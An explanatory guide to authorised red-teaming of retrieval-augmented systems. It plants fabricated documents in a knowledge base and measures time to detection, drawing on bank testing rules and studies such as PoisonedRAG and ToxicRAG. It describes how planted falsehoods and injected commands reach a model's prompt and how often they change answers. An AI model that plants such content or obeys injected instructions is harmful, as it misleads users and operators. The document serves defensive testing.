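# Red-teaming retrieval-augmented systems with fabricated documents and measuring time to detection

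## How fabricated documents enter a retrieval-augmented system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents for each question, and a language model uses them to answer. Companies use RAG for customer-service assistants, staff help desks and technical search, because a model's training data does not include a firm's internal rules or last month's price list. The documents the system can draw on form its knowledge base. An operator can change the system's answers by editing the knowledge base, without changing the model, and a reader can often trace an answer to the page it came from.

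Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker can steer a retrieval-augmented system's answers by changing the external content it draws on, without touching the model or the user's question.

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In a retrieval-augmented system, a red team can plant fabricated documents in the knowledge base, follow each one from storage to answer, and measure how long the operator takes to notice and remove it. The time to detection runs from a stated start, such as when the document becomes searchable, until a defender recognises it as false or suspect.

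### One document's path to an answer

Eric (2026), a blogger on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, used invented data in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination") to test a false version of a shop's returns policy. The policy's owner published and approved a version that allowed returns for 30 days. An outside editor then published a version that allowed 180 days, which nobody reviewed. The false version was an ordinary policy with a wrong number in it and contained no commands to the model.

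A fabricated document enters the system when someone uploads it, a synchronisation job copies it from a shared drive, or a crawler (a program that fetches web pages on a schedule) picks it up. Software then converts the file to plain text. Eric's pipeline took in the newest unrevoked version without checking its review status, so the newer 180-day text replaced the 30-day one. Eric built that flaw in on purpose, and other platforms may check more.

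Next the software cuts the text into chunks, each perhaps a paragraph long, which it stores and retrieves separately. A chunk containing the words "customers may return goods within 180 days" loses the page's header, author and approval stamp unless the software copies them onto it. Chunking can therefore easily lose a document's provenance, which is the record of who added or changed it, when, and from which source.

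An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) arranged so that texts on similar matters point in similar directions. The searchable store of chunks and their vectors is the index. When a customer asks how long she has to return a coat, the same model converts her question into a vector *q*, and the software compares it with the vector *c* of each chunk, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

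cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

A value near 1 means a close match in subject, whether or not the text is true. The sentences with 30 days and 180 days differ by one number, so both match the customer's question about equally well.

The software keeps the *k* best matches, where *k* is a setting the operator chooses. It may drop chunks the user isn't allowed to read, and may pass the rest through a reranker, another model that reorders them. It then puts the remaining chunks, the customer's question and the operator's standing instructions into the prompt, the full text that goes to the language model. The model generates an answer giving a 180-day return window, perhaps with a link to the shop's own policy page.

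A false document can fail at several points on this path. Eric (2026) tested these points separately in *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解* ("The attack surface of RAG architecture"), running 15 trials on a small local system that ranked chunks by the words they shared with the question, without embeddings. In five trials, the collection held only the genuine refund policy. In another five, it also held a hostile document, but the retriever returned only one chunk, the genuine one. In the last five, the retriever returned two chunks and the hostile text reached the prompt, but the model still gave the correct 30-day answer every time.

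That result offers little reassurance. Eric ran only five trials of one model, the hostile document contained commands, which a model can recognise and ignore, and the correct policy was beside it in the prompt. A single wrong number gives a model much less to recognise. In Eric's test of the 180-day policy, the false version reached the prompt in all five trials after it was indexed, and continued to do so after Eric revoked the source, until the collection was rebuilt. The record-keeping has more lasting value, because Eric logged separately for every trial in the hostile-document test whether the text was in the collection, the retrieved chunks, the prompt and the response. An exercise needs the same four entries for each planted document to distinguish a false policy that no question has yet retrieved from one that customers have been reading for a week.

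### Who can write to the knowledge base

Whether a false policy reaches the index depends on who can write to the sources that feed the index. A company assistant often draws on several sources with very different access controls.

| Source | Who can write to it | How a false refund policy could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drives, wikis, policy pages | Employees, outside collaborators with editing rights, anyone using a stolen account | An edit to the official page |
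| Support tickets and e-mail | Customers, and anyone else who can send a message | A message that misstates the limit, which the system indexes along with the rest of the ticket |
| Partner and supplier feeds | The partner's staff, or an intruder in the partner's systems | A new batch of terms that nobody checks for integrity or version |
| Open web pages | The site's owner, or whoever takes over the site or its lapsed domain | A scheduled crawl of a page that has changed hands |

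In *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, the security non-profit OWASP lists insiders, prompts, data seeding and unverified data providers as sources of poisoned data, and notes that poisoning can also be accidental. Review often does little to stop either deliberate or accidental poisoning. Eric describes approval steps that check a file's format but never its content, its author or the cases it applies to.

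Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* recommends monitoring write access. It says that an attacker who poisons a retrieval index has first obtained a stolen credential, an over-permissioned service account, an abused cloud entitlement or an insider's position. All of these leave traces in logs that security teams already collect, while the false text leaves none. This monitoring is useful against an intruder on a shared drive, but much less so against false text in support tickets and web pages. A customer who writes to support, or a stranger who publishes a page the crawler visits, already has the access the attack needs, so there is no stolen password to detect.

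Outsiders can often work out which sources a retrieval-augmented system draws on. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists this step as Gather RAG-Indexed Targets. An attacker reads the system's public documentation, or asks the system questions and notes the references it gives for customers to check its answers.

### Fabrication, injection and training-data poisoning

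People who write about "poisoned" AI systems may mean any of several attacks, and these call for different detectors and different repairs.

A fabricated document states a falsehood. When the 180-day policy is in its prompt, the model works as intended by repeating the number. An indirect prompt injection instead gives the model instructions, such as to disregard the operator's rules or disclose confidential data, through a document, web page or e-mail that the system will retrieve. A filter that searches for commands may catch an injection, but it will find nothing in the refund policy, which reads like every other policy on the drive.

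Poisoned training data changes the model itself. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study cited by Vectra AI, researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in a training corpus with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to pass on medical errors. Deleting a file cannot undo this, and the practical remedy is expensive retraining on clean data. A fabricated document in a knowledge base does not change the model, so removing the document and every copy of it from the index leaves the system with only the genuine policy to answer from.

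Fabrication and injection can overlap, since one file can contain both a false claim and a command. Vectra AI separates them by duration, with an injection typically ending with the session and poisoning persisting across users. That distinction works for a command typed into a chat window, but not for one stored in an indexed document, which comes back whenever a question retrieves it. Xu and colleagues sort attacks by the point where the attacker first acts, so they count papers that plant commands in a knowledge base as knowledge poisoning. Only 1 of the 64 attack papers in their survey has the exploitation of retrieved text as its main category. A published figure for "RAG poisoning" may therefore describe planted falsehoods, planted commands or a mixture, and anyone comparing such figures has to check what the planted text contained.

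### Where the catalogues place the threat

Standard classifications help operators file findings and look up countermeasures. In MITRE ATLAS, the false refund policy belongs under RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), in which an adversary puts malicious content where a RAG system will index it, so that it surfaces in later conversations. The definition includes false or misleading information as well as prompt injections. A related entry, Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066), covers writing such content, which can appear in a document without a prompt injection.

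False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) covers text inside an otherwise regular entry that the model mistakes for a separate retrieved document, which is much narrower than the name suggests. For example, a page on delivery times might contain a passage with its own title, author and date that the model takes for a refund policy. The knowledge base lists only the delivery page, so, according to MITRE, the false document bypasses data-monitoring tools and nobody can delete it directly. A false policy uploaded as its own file is not an example of AML.T0071, because it has its own record and an administrator who finds it can remove it. An exercise that plants only whole files has therefore not tested AML.T0071, and its report should use a broader heading.

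Vectra AI's crosswalk of the July 2026 release lists two countermeasures against RAG Poisoning: guardrails on generative AI, and red-teaming. The release pairs a third, maintaining dataset provenance, with the poisoning of training data but not with RAG Poisoning. This is an odd gap, because checking who had approved the 180-day policy would have kept it out of the system.

The other widely used catalogue is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks to software built on large language models. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition 3 August 2026 and maps its entries to ATLAS and other frameworks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists data and model poisoning fifth (LLM05:2026) and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth (LLM09:2026).

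The refund policy falls first under LLM05. Vectra AI quotes the 2026 entry as covering cases where "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts", which includes a careless synchronisation job as well as deliberate sabotage. The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, already covered embedding data as well as training data. LLM09 is harder to delimit. Eric summarises it as covering faults peculiar to vector search, such as manipulated similarity rankings, failures to separate customers' data, and faulty filters. The vendor CyberSaint, in *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, says the entry includes pipelines that take in poisoned documents, which overlaps with LLM05. Eric's division is more useful for an exercise because it matches each heading to a different fix. A false policy that got in because nobody reviewed it is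 an LLM05 finding. If it also reached another company's customers on the same platform because the index did not separate the two companies' data, that is an LLM09 finding.

### What a success rate leaves out

Researchers usually measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of target questions that the system answers with the false claim. PoisonedRAG, a much-cited attack from 2025, reached 90%. Researchers plant the text, ask the questions and check the replies against answers they already know. No operator takes part, so the rate does not measure whether one would notice the attack.

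In an invented example, the assistants at two shops each give the 180-day answer every time, to 20 customers a day. At one shop, the owner of the policy spots the stray version after two days, when 40 customers have received the answer. The other shop discovers it after 90 days, through a run of disputed refunds, when 1,800 customers have received it. Both attacks score 100%, but the shops differ in exposure, the number of answers a planted document influenced before anyone contained it. Exposure depends heavily on time to detection.

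Detection may be slow because nothing crashes when an assistant quotes the wrong refund period. The reply is fluent, and its link leads to a real page in the shop's own collection. ATLAS lists correctly citing an adversary's data as one way to make an answer look trustworthy. Vectra AI reviewed several 2026 industry reports and found no figure for how often data poisoning of any kind occurs. Documents that nobody has detected also produce no incident reports to count.

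Research has also concentrated on attacks. Among the 135 works in their survey, Xu and colleagues found 42 attack papers that mainly targeted the knowledge base before retrieval, against 4 defence papers that focused on its integrity, provenance and repair. This ratio somewhat overstates the neglect of defence, because each paper received one main category, experts chose the final set from 552 eligible works, and many defences that operate later, during retrieval or when the model processes the text, also target planted documents. But those later defences often assume that false text looks unusual, and Xu and colleagues single out fluent text that fits its surroundings as a challenge for them. They also found that 31 of the 64 attack papers considered broad aims, such as steering a whole family of future questions or extracting unknown records, compared with 2 of 56 defence papers and 1 of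 15 evaluation papers. A false refund policy, for example, can affect answers about returns however a customer words the question, so checking one test question will not show how far the effect has spread.

Measuring whether anyone notices the planted document requires a red team and a blue team. The red team consists of authorised people who act as the attacker. They write the false policy, place it and record when it became searchable. The blue team monitors and defends the system. Its members are often not told about the exercise, because defenders who expect a planted document search harder than usual, which makes their detection time a poor measure of normal performance. A control team, a small group that knows about the exercise, supervises both teams and can stop it immediately, for instance if the assistant starts promising real customers 180 days.

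## Planning an authorised exercise

The control team first decides what it wants to learn from the exercise. A shop might want to know how long a false statement on its policy pages would go unnoticed. Measuring that requires real staff doing their ordinary work for several weeks. If the shop only wants to know whether a new detector flags false documents, an afternoon of testing on a copy of the system may be enough.

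The exercise needs a question that specifies the documents, the sources, the defenders and the period. For example, the shop could plant 24 false documents on its staff wiki and shared drive and ask what share of them the people who run the assistant recognise within 30 days. The control team should write down the question and how it will calculate the answer before the red team places anything, so that a manager who dislikes the result can't choose a more flattering measure afterwards.

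### Rules borrowed from bank testing

Financial regulators have detailed rules for threat-led penetration testing, which means supervised, unannounced attacks on a firm's live systems. Testers study which attackers are likely to target the firm and imitate their methods, while almost nobody in the firm knows about the test. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes a procedure that authorities across the European Union can adopt voluntarily. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) makes much the same procedure binding on large banks, insurers, trading venues and similar firms. The Bank of England runs a comparable scheme called CBEST.

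Preparing a bank test can take six months. An outside firm then spends about four weeks gathering intelligence on likely attackers. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report to the control team at least once a week. Afterwards, the two sides have up to 10 weeks to write their reports and go through the attack together.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the control team as small as possible, led by someone with direct access to senior management and a mandate to run the whole test. It estimates that this person spends 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the 14 or 15 weeks of red-team work. A bank's control team also works with a test manager from the supervising authority, who can refuse to recognise a test that breaks the rules. A shop has no such test manager, but an internal auditor could do a similar job.

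The regulators wrote these rules with network intruders in mind. Testers may sit undetected on a bank's server for 12 weeks without doing any damage, but a false refund page left up that long would mislead customers every day. A shop that copies the bank timetable therefore needs to plant false claims that can safely stay in place for 12 weeks, or to limit how many people may receive them.

The bank rules partly cover this kind of exercise. The European Commission requires the control team to consider corrupted data and effects on third parties, and requires at least one scenario to involve compromised data integrity. A bank whose assistant supports a critical function could probably use planted documents in that scenario.

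Banks also test rarely. According to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow, the law requires a test at least every three years, and the ECB cites cost as a reason not to test too often. Much of a shop's knowledge base may change in three years, and planting two dozen documents is much less work than attacking a bank, so an operator can reasonably repeat the exercise once or twice a year.

### Authorisation and scope

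A red team needs written permission to plant false documents, because without it the team looks like an intruder. The authorisation should name the people who may plant documents, the sources and accounts they may use, the start and end dates, and the people who can stop the exercise. A lawyer should check it, and then someone with authority over the knowledge base should sign it. When the test is of a bank, the bank's management body approves the scope.

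The European Commission forbids testers from making any "uncontrolled modification of information" in the firm's systems. Planting a document modifies information, so the authorisation must include controls on the change. The control team can provide these by approving the exact text in advance, recording where the document is placed and setting a date for removing it.

Permission covers only what the signatory controls. The shop's director can approve a false page on the shop's wiki, but not on a supplier's website or in a public encyclopedia. To test the web crawler, the red team can publish the page on a domain the shop owns and add that domain to the crawler's list. If another company hosts the index, that company must also agree. The ECB suggests an early, confidential conversation with a trusted contact at the provider, who can then join the control team.

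The exercise will also log real users' questions, since the control team has to check which answers contain a planted claim. The authorisation should specify who may read those logs and how long they may keep them.

Finally, the scope should define the blue team. In a bank test, the blue team is the staff who defend the firm's network and information systems, including staff at outside suppliers. The people best placed to recognise a false returns policy may work outside security, such as the employee who wrote the real policy or someone who answers the phone in the call centre. If the scope leaves them out, the testers could record a document as missed even though the call centre had identified it in the first week.

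### Production or a replica

A replica is a separate copy of the documents, index, model and settings that no real user can reach. The red team can put any claim in it, including a 180-day refund period, and repeat the test as often as it likes. A replica is enough to test whether a false document reaches the prompt, or whether an automatic detector flags it.

A replica is a poor place to measure how long people take to notice a fabricated document. Customers do not use it, so they cannot complain about its answers, and the person responsible for, say, the returns policy does not read a copy of the wiki. The blue team may not monitor the replica either. Replicas also go out of date, so one made in March will lack a filter that the operator added in April.

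The ECB requires tests on live production systems, where real staff and procedures can respond. A firm may also include test and backup systems, as long as this does not weaken the test of its critical functions. Testing on live systems can crash them and lose or alter data, among other risks. The ECB accepts these risks and relies on the control team to manage them.

The shop could also put the fabricated documents in its live index and use access controls to show them only to a few test accounts. Document owners and the blue team could still come across the files and their log entries, but customers would not see the false claims. This design can't measure detection by ordinary readers, and customers could see the claims if the access filter fails, so the red team should test the filter with a true document first.

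Most operators should probably test dangerous claims in a replica and harmless ones in production. They should report the two results separately, because a detection time measured in one doesn't apply to the other.

### Stop conditions

The ECB lets the control team halt a test at any time if it is worried about damage to a system. With false text the damage builds up quietly, one answer at a time, so the team should agree specific conditions in advance. The shop might withdraw its planted documents if:

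- the assistant gives a planted claim to more than 50 real users
- anyone loses money, or makes a wasted journey, because of a claim
- a claim turns up in another system or outside the company
- a real security incident begins
- nobody on the control team is available to remove a document.

The control team must be able to see when a condition applies. A simple program can search new answers for the planted claims every hour and alert a member of the team. The limit on users should depend on the claim. At 20 questions a day, a document would reach the limit of 50 on the third day, which is too soon for a 30-day exercise. The shop could choose a subject that fewer people ask about, or raise the limit if the claim is trivial.

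The blue team's reaction can also do damage. For the bank tests, the ECB gives the examples of defenders shutting down critical servers or filing a police report. Defenders who find a false document might take the whole assistant offline, delete a folder of genuine policies or accuse the employee whose account uploaded it. Red teams should therefore use accounts created for the exercise, not a real colleague's. The ECB tells the control team to step in only when an escalation would have an unwanted business impact or involve outsiders inappropriately. Otherwise the team should let the response run, because the exercise also measures the response.

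Before placing any false document, the red team should place a true one, remove it and check that the assistant no longer retrieves it. If this rehearsal fails, the operator isn't ready to place false documents in production.

### Choosing claims

A planted claim has to stay false for the whole exercise. A false opening date for a new branch is a bad choice, because builders may finish early and make it true. A defender should also be able to disprove the claim within a few minutes using a genuine record. Otherwise the teams may argue over whether the blue team was right to flag it.

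The control team can judge whether a claim is harmless by asking what the least careful reader would do if they believed it. The table applies this test to some invented claims.

| False claim | How to check it | What a believer might do | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second branch opened in 2009 (it opened in 2011) | Company history | Repeat the wrong year | Production |
| The staff newsletter comes out on Tuesdays (it comes out on Thursdays) | Newsletter archive | Look for it two days early | Production |
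| Customers can return goods for 180 days (the limit is 30) | Returns policy | Miss the real deadline | Replica |
| A cleaning spray is safe on food | Product label | Become ill | Replica, with no outside readers |

Fabricated claims about money, health, safety, legal rights, security procedures or named people do not belong in production. Fabricated text can also attract people who want to use it for something else, though a trivial error, such as the wrong day for a newsletter, is unlikely to. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. One had helped to fabricate reports of weather disasters with entertaining details, and said that managers considered using the material to promote the product on social media.

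An exercise that plants harmless errors will probably overstate how long a costly one would go undetected. Customers who lose money because of a false refund policy complain, and their complaints can expose the error, but a wrong opening year for a branch gives them no reason to complain. The red team can reduce this problem by putting a trivial error where an important one might appear. For example, a short page on the history of the returns policy, with the wrong year of adoption, goes to the same owner and through the same review as the policy. The red team should not plant a near-copy of the policy, because the copy would give customers outdated terms if the real policy changed during the exercise.

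A fabricated document about an invented product is safer still, and the product's name is easy to find in the logs. But no customer will ask about a product that does not exist, so the red team has to ask the questions itself, and the exercise does not measure exposure in ordinary use.

### Spreading the documents and adding controls

If the red team uploads all 24 false documents from one account, an employee who suspects one can find the other 23 in a minute by checking the account's upload history. The shop would then have 24 detection times but would have learned little more than it could from a single document.

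Planted documents should differ in topic, source, account and plausibility. Varying the topic and source exposes the documents to different experts and review processes. Using several accounts stops one discovery from exposing every document. Plausibility matters because staff may immediately spot a claim that contradicts common knowledge but miss one they would have to look up. Before the exercise, the control team can swear a few employees outside the blue team to secrecy and have them rate how plausible each claim is.

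The red team also has to combine these features evenly. If every implausible document were on the wiki and every plausible one on the shared drive, quick detections on the wiki could be due to the source or the text. Three topics, two sources and two levels of plausibility make 12 combinations, so the shop can plant two documents for each. It can then compare 12 documents on the wiki with 12 similar ones on the drive, although two documents are too few to draw much of a conclusion about any single combination. The red team should assign accounts and placement dates at random, so that a busy week for the blue team doesn't affect only one kind of document.

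The exercise also needs control documents, which are true, harmless and equally new. They should match the planted documents in length, format, source, account and date, so that the only consistent difference is whether the text is true. The blue team must not know which documents are which.

For example, suppose the shop adds 24 controls and the blue team flags 20 of the 24 false documents. If the team also flags 19 of the controls (a false positive rate of 79%), it is reacting to unfamiliar uploads and can hardly tell true from false. Removing everything it flagged would delete almost as many good pages as bad ones. If it flags only one control (4%), the 20 detections are much better evidence that it can recognise false documents. The shop could not tell these two cases apart without the controls.

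Because there are only 24 controls, the blue team's real false positive rate could be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence, even if it flagged none of them. The controls also measure false alarms only among new documents. To measure them among older pages, the control team has to look at the blue team's ordinary alerts during the same period.

### The sealed register

The control team records every planted and control document in a register. The blue team and the assistant must not have access to it. The assistant could otherwise index the register and quote it to anyone who asked. An invented extract, with shortened hashes, might look like this.

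| Identifier | Type | Hash | Location | Start time | Withdrawal date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-07 | False | 9c41…e2 | Wiki, company history | 2 March, 09:14 | 1 April |
| D-08 | Control | 51fa…07 | Wiki, company history | 2 March, 11:40 | 1 April |
| D-09 | False | e83b…6d | Shared drive, newsletters | 5 March, 14:02 | 4 April |

A hash is a string of characters that a standard function, such as SHA-256, calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash. The control team can use the hash to prove that the document the blue team found is the one the red team planted, unedited.

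The index holds chunks of the converted text, so the hash of the original file will not match anything in it. The register should therefore also hold a hash of the converted text and the identifiers of the chunks. A hash cannot find a paraphrase, so the register also needs the claim itself, the true version, the place to check it, the account and the plausibility rating. The team has to decide in advance which event counts as the start time, usually when the document becomes searchable.

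The control team seals the register by calculating a hash of the whole file and giving it to an auditor before the first document goes in. If someone later removes an embarrassing entry, the file's hash will no longer match the auditor's copy. Start times aren't known at that point, so the team adds them later to a dated log and sends the auditor a new hash after each addition. At least two members of the team should be able to open the register at any hour, because they need it to withdraw a document quickly.

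The red team may fail to get a document into a source, perhaps because a reviewer rejects it. In bank tests, the control team can then give the testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, and record it. The shop's control team can similarly place the document in the source and note in the register that it did so. The time from indexing to detection still counts, but this document can't show whether an outsider could have planted it. The team should also record the reviewer's rejection as a result.

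### Unannounced or joint

The European Commission requires secrecy because defenders who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. The ECB warns that a bank that improperly tells its defenders about a test may not receive a certificate for it.

Because of this secrecy, the blue team may spend days on a problem its own colleagues created, and some of its members will resent it. Control team members have to hide what they are doing from people they work with every day, and the ECB suggests they sign a non-disclosure agreement for their own protection. The shop can ease these problems by telling all staff once a year that exercises take place, without giving dates. That may make people slightly more alert all year, which the shop would presumably welcome.

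In a joint exercise, called purple teaming, the red team shows the blue team each document and they trace it through the system together. They may discover within an hour that the logs do not record which chunks reached the prompt, whereas an unannounced exercise could run for 30 days before anyone noticed. Joint work is cheaper and teaches more per hour, but it can't measure how long detection takes in normal conditions. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows it during the active test only as a last resort, when the test would otherwise end early, and bank testers hold a full joint session afterwards. An operator that wants both kinds of exercise should also run the unannounced one first, because staff who have just studied 24 planted documents will be expecting more.

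An early discovery can end the surprise. If the blue team recognises one document on the third day, it will search for others. In such cases, the European Commission requires the control team to propose a way of continuing in secret, which the test manager must approve. In the shop's exercise, the control team can let the search continue. Its report should separate the first detection from later ones, because the blue team was already alert by then.

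### When attackers and defenders are the same people

All these rules assume that the red and blue teams are separate, but Ren and colleagues found that they often were not. One participant described a job that included simulating attacks, analysing the results and recommending fixes. Another participant's team divided up the areas to attack, then worked out how to fix the problems they found.

If the same person would both plant the documents and be responsible for detecting them, a company cannot run an unannounced exercise without bringing in someone else. Working closely with developers can also narrow the attacks that red-teamers try. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults in the areas that training covered and become less creative.

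Where the teams were separate, they were often unequal. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another case the red team was four part-time interns. Managers sometimes took sides. One participant said his boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the blue team should win. Another, from the team that had fabricated the weather reports, said furious managers ordered the attacks to stop.

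These are individual accounts from a small group recruited partly through its own contacts. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and they mostly tested AI systems for harmful output, not for false documents. The interviews cannot show how common such pressure is, but it would especially damage a measurement of detection time, because a manager could improve the result with a single hint to the blue team. A signed plan and a sealed register make the results harder to alter later, though they can't prevent a hint.

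A bank that uses its own employees as testers must have a team leader and at least two other testers, all employed by the bank or its group for the past 12 months. The ECB adds that none of them may belong to the incident team or do blue-team work during an incident. An organisation with only two IT staff can't meet these conditions. It can hire an outsider to plant the documents, or run a joint exercise in a replica without reporting a detection time.

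### Withdrawal and debrief

The red team removes every planted document on its withdrawal date, whether or not anyone has found it. The shop has to depart from the bank rules here. The ECB prefers to leave the clean-up until the two teams have reviewed the attack together, which may be 10 weeks after it ends, so that the defenders can examine the traces. A disabled intrusion tool can stay on a server for defenders to study, but a false document left in the index keeps producing false answers. The red team should therefore remove the documents before the debrief and keep copies, logs and a snapshot of the index in a replica for the teams to examine. It should then ask the test questions again to check that the false claims have gone.

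The control team tells the blue team about the exercise once the fabricated documents have been removed. Before showing them the register, it should ask for a list of every document they had found suspicious, with the times and log entries, because people who have seen the answers easily come to believe they had noticed something odd. In banks' exercises, the defenders write their report after receiving the testers' report, but they must also supply the log entries for each detection.

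The two teams go through the timeline of each fabricated document together. Bank tests allow four weeks for the red team's report and 10 weeks for the joint session, which is too slow for an exercise of this size. If the session takes place within a week or two, staff may still remember why they ignored a strange answer. The ECB stresses that a test has no pass or fail result, and the report should describe procedures without naming the people who missed a document.

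In its debrief, for example, the shop might learn that the false newsletter day first reached a reader on day 6. On day 8 an employee told the help desk that the assistant had the newsletter day wrong, and the help desk closed the ticket as an ordinary AI mistake. Nobody looked up the page behind the answer, so the document stayed in the index until its withdrawal date. The shop can fix this by having the help desk send every such ticket to the source page's owner, with a link to the page.

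## From planted document to false answer

In the shop's invented debrief, a reader first saw the false newsletter day on day 6. Counting how many planted documents pass each stage on the way to a reader shows how likely that was and where the other documents stopped.

### The chain of probabilities

Each stage can have a letter:

- *I*: the software indexes the document
- *R*: a relevant question retrieves it
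- *C*: the software places it in the prompt, the model's context
- *A*: the answer repeats the false claim because of the document
- *U*: the user accepts the claim.

Every stage requires the one before it, so the chance of getting through all five is a product:

P(*U*) = P(*I*) × P(*R* | *I*) × P(*C* | *R*) × P(*A* | *C*) × P(*U* | *A*)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(*A* | *C*) is the share of prompts containing the document that lead to the false answer. The control team should ask the same questions before planting anything, because a model sometimes gives the same false answer without the document.

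Suppose the shop submits its 24 false documents and counts what happens to them.

| Stage | Invented count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed | 18 of 24 documents | 0.75 |
| Retrieved | 300 of 500 relevant questions | 0.60 |
| In the prompt | 240 of 300 | 0.80 |
| Repeated in the answer | 120 of 240 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by the user | 84 of 120 | 0.70 |

The product is 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.126. A relevant question about a randomly chosen planted document therefore has about a 13% chance of leaving a user with a false belief. The first row counts documents and the others count questions, so this figure assumes that the six rejected documents, if accepted, would each have attracted as many questions as the others and passed the later stages at the same rates.

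For a document already in the index, the first factor drops out and the chance per question rises to 16.8%. After ten independent questions, the chance that at least one user has accepted the claim is 1 − 0.832¹⁰, or 84%. Real questions are not independent, though. An average retrieval rate of 0.60 can mean that some planted documents turn up for nearly every question and others for none, so the team should report the rate for each document as well as the average.

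The attack success rate covers only the middle of this chain. Researchers put the documents in the index themselves, so P(*I*) is 1, and they don't measure what happens after the answer. In the shop's example, the attack success rate would be 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 24%.

### Documents that no question retrieves

Suppose that 5 of the 18 fabricated documents in the index are never retrieved during the exercise, while the other 13 each produce at least one false answer. The five still test the checks on new material, such as a reviewer, a file scanner or a notice to the page's owner. They don't test the monitoring of answers, because no answer contained their claims. If answer monitoring catches false claims from 4 of the 13, its detection rate is 31%. Dividing by 18 would give 22%, because it would count the five unretrieved documents as misses.

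The red team can ask the missing questions itself. This fairly tests a program that scans every answer, but not a process that relies on complaints, because no ordinary user sees the reply. The team should record its questions separately from users' questions.

An unretrieved document can still cause harm later. If nobody asks about the newsletter until next month, the system could still retrieve the false day then, which is a good reason to test the ingestion checks separately.

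### Five planted texts per question

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet to change an answer. Under the retrieval condition, the text must be among the *k* texts that the software retrieves for the question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the false answer when the planted text is its only context.

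The retrieval condition matches the second stage of the chain. The generation condition is related to P(*A* | *C*) but is easier to meet, because a real prompt usually also contains true text.

The researchers chose 100 questions for each of three public collections and planted five texts per question. They retrieved five texts for each question and had Google's PaLM 2 model write the answers. These results are for a simulated attacker with no access to the retriever, the component that finds matching texts.

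| Collection | Genuine texts | Planted share of retrieved texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% |

The attack succeeded 88% to 98% of the time against seven other models. With a larger index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, it still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions.

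The third column largely explains these rates. There were five planted texts for five places in the prompt, so they filled almost all of them, and the model rarely saw the true answer. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five texts were planted. With one, the success rate was between 44% and 54%, depending on the collection. With three it was 78% to 84%, and with five it was 99% or 100%. A red team that plants one false page per claim can therefore expect a success rate closer to the 44% to 54% range than to the often-quoted 97%.

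Planted texts that are retrieved more often don't necessarily produce more false answers. On NQ, texts that matched the question but asserted no answer filled every place in the prompt, yet produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Texts that stated the falsehood, with nothing added to help retrieval, took about half the places and succeeded on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, the same kind of plain text succeeded every time. A red-team exercise can therefore use ordinary false pages, without special tuning, and still produce false answers to detect. Testers also can't estimate the success rate by multiplying the retrieval rate for one kind of document by the answer rate for another.

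The researchers counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. This wrongly included replies that mentioned the claim and then corrected it, and missed replies that worded the answer differently, such as "two" when the target was "2". When people checked GPT-4's NQ replies, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%. The shop's hourly search for planted claims will make both kinds of mistake, so someone should read a sample of the answers.

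### One planted text per question

Later studies allowed attackers fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same limit to their own attack and to four earlier ones, including PoisonedRAG. They tested the attacks on four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each.

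| Collection | Genuine passages indexed | ToxicRAG | PoisonedRAG, one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 115–127 | 86–91% | 30–46% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 74–80% | 22–46% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 61–63% | 34–43% |

The PoisonedRAG figures roughly match the 44% to 54% that Zou and colleagues found with one planted text in the prompt. ToxicRAG's rates were much higher, so a single document can be enough, at least against small models.

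However, the indexes were tiny, and each held the planted documents for all 100 questions. These documents made up nearly half of the NQ index. The average NQ prompt contained more than two planted documents, at most one of which was about the question. A false page in a company's index would normally be surrounded by far more genuine text.

MS-MARCO is the most realistic of the three tests, because planted documents made up only about 1% of its index. The retriever returned at least one planted document for 66% of questions, and the models gave the false answer to 61% to 63%. If every false answer came from a planted document, the models repeated the false claim at least 92% of the time when such a document was retrieved. When the attack failed, it was usually because no planted document was retrieved.

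Planted documents that ranked high in the search results did not always produce false answers. On NQ, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions in the PoisonedRAG test and 47% in the ToxicRAG test, yet ToxicRAG changed at least about twice as many answers. The comparison is rough because Lu and colleagues counted any planted document in these rankings, including those written for other questions. Even so, the results suggest that checking search rank can't replace reading the answers.

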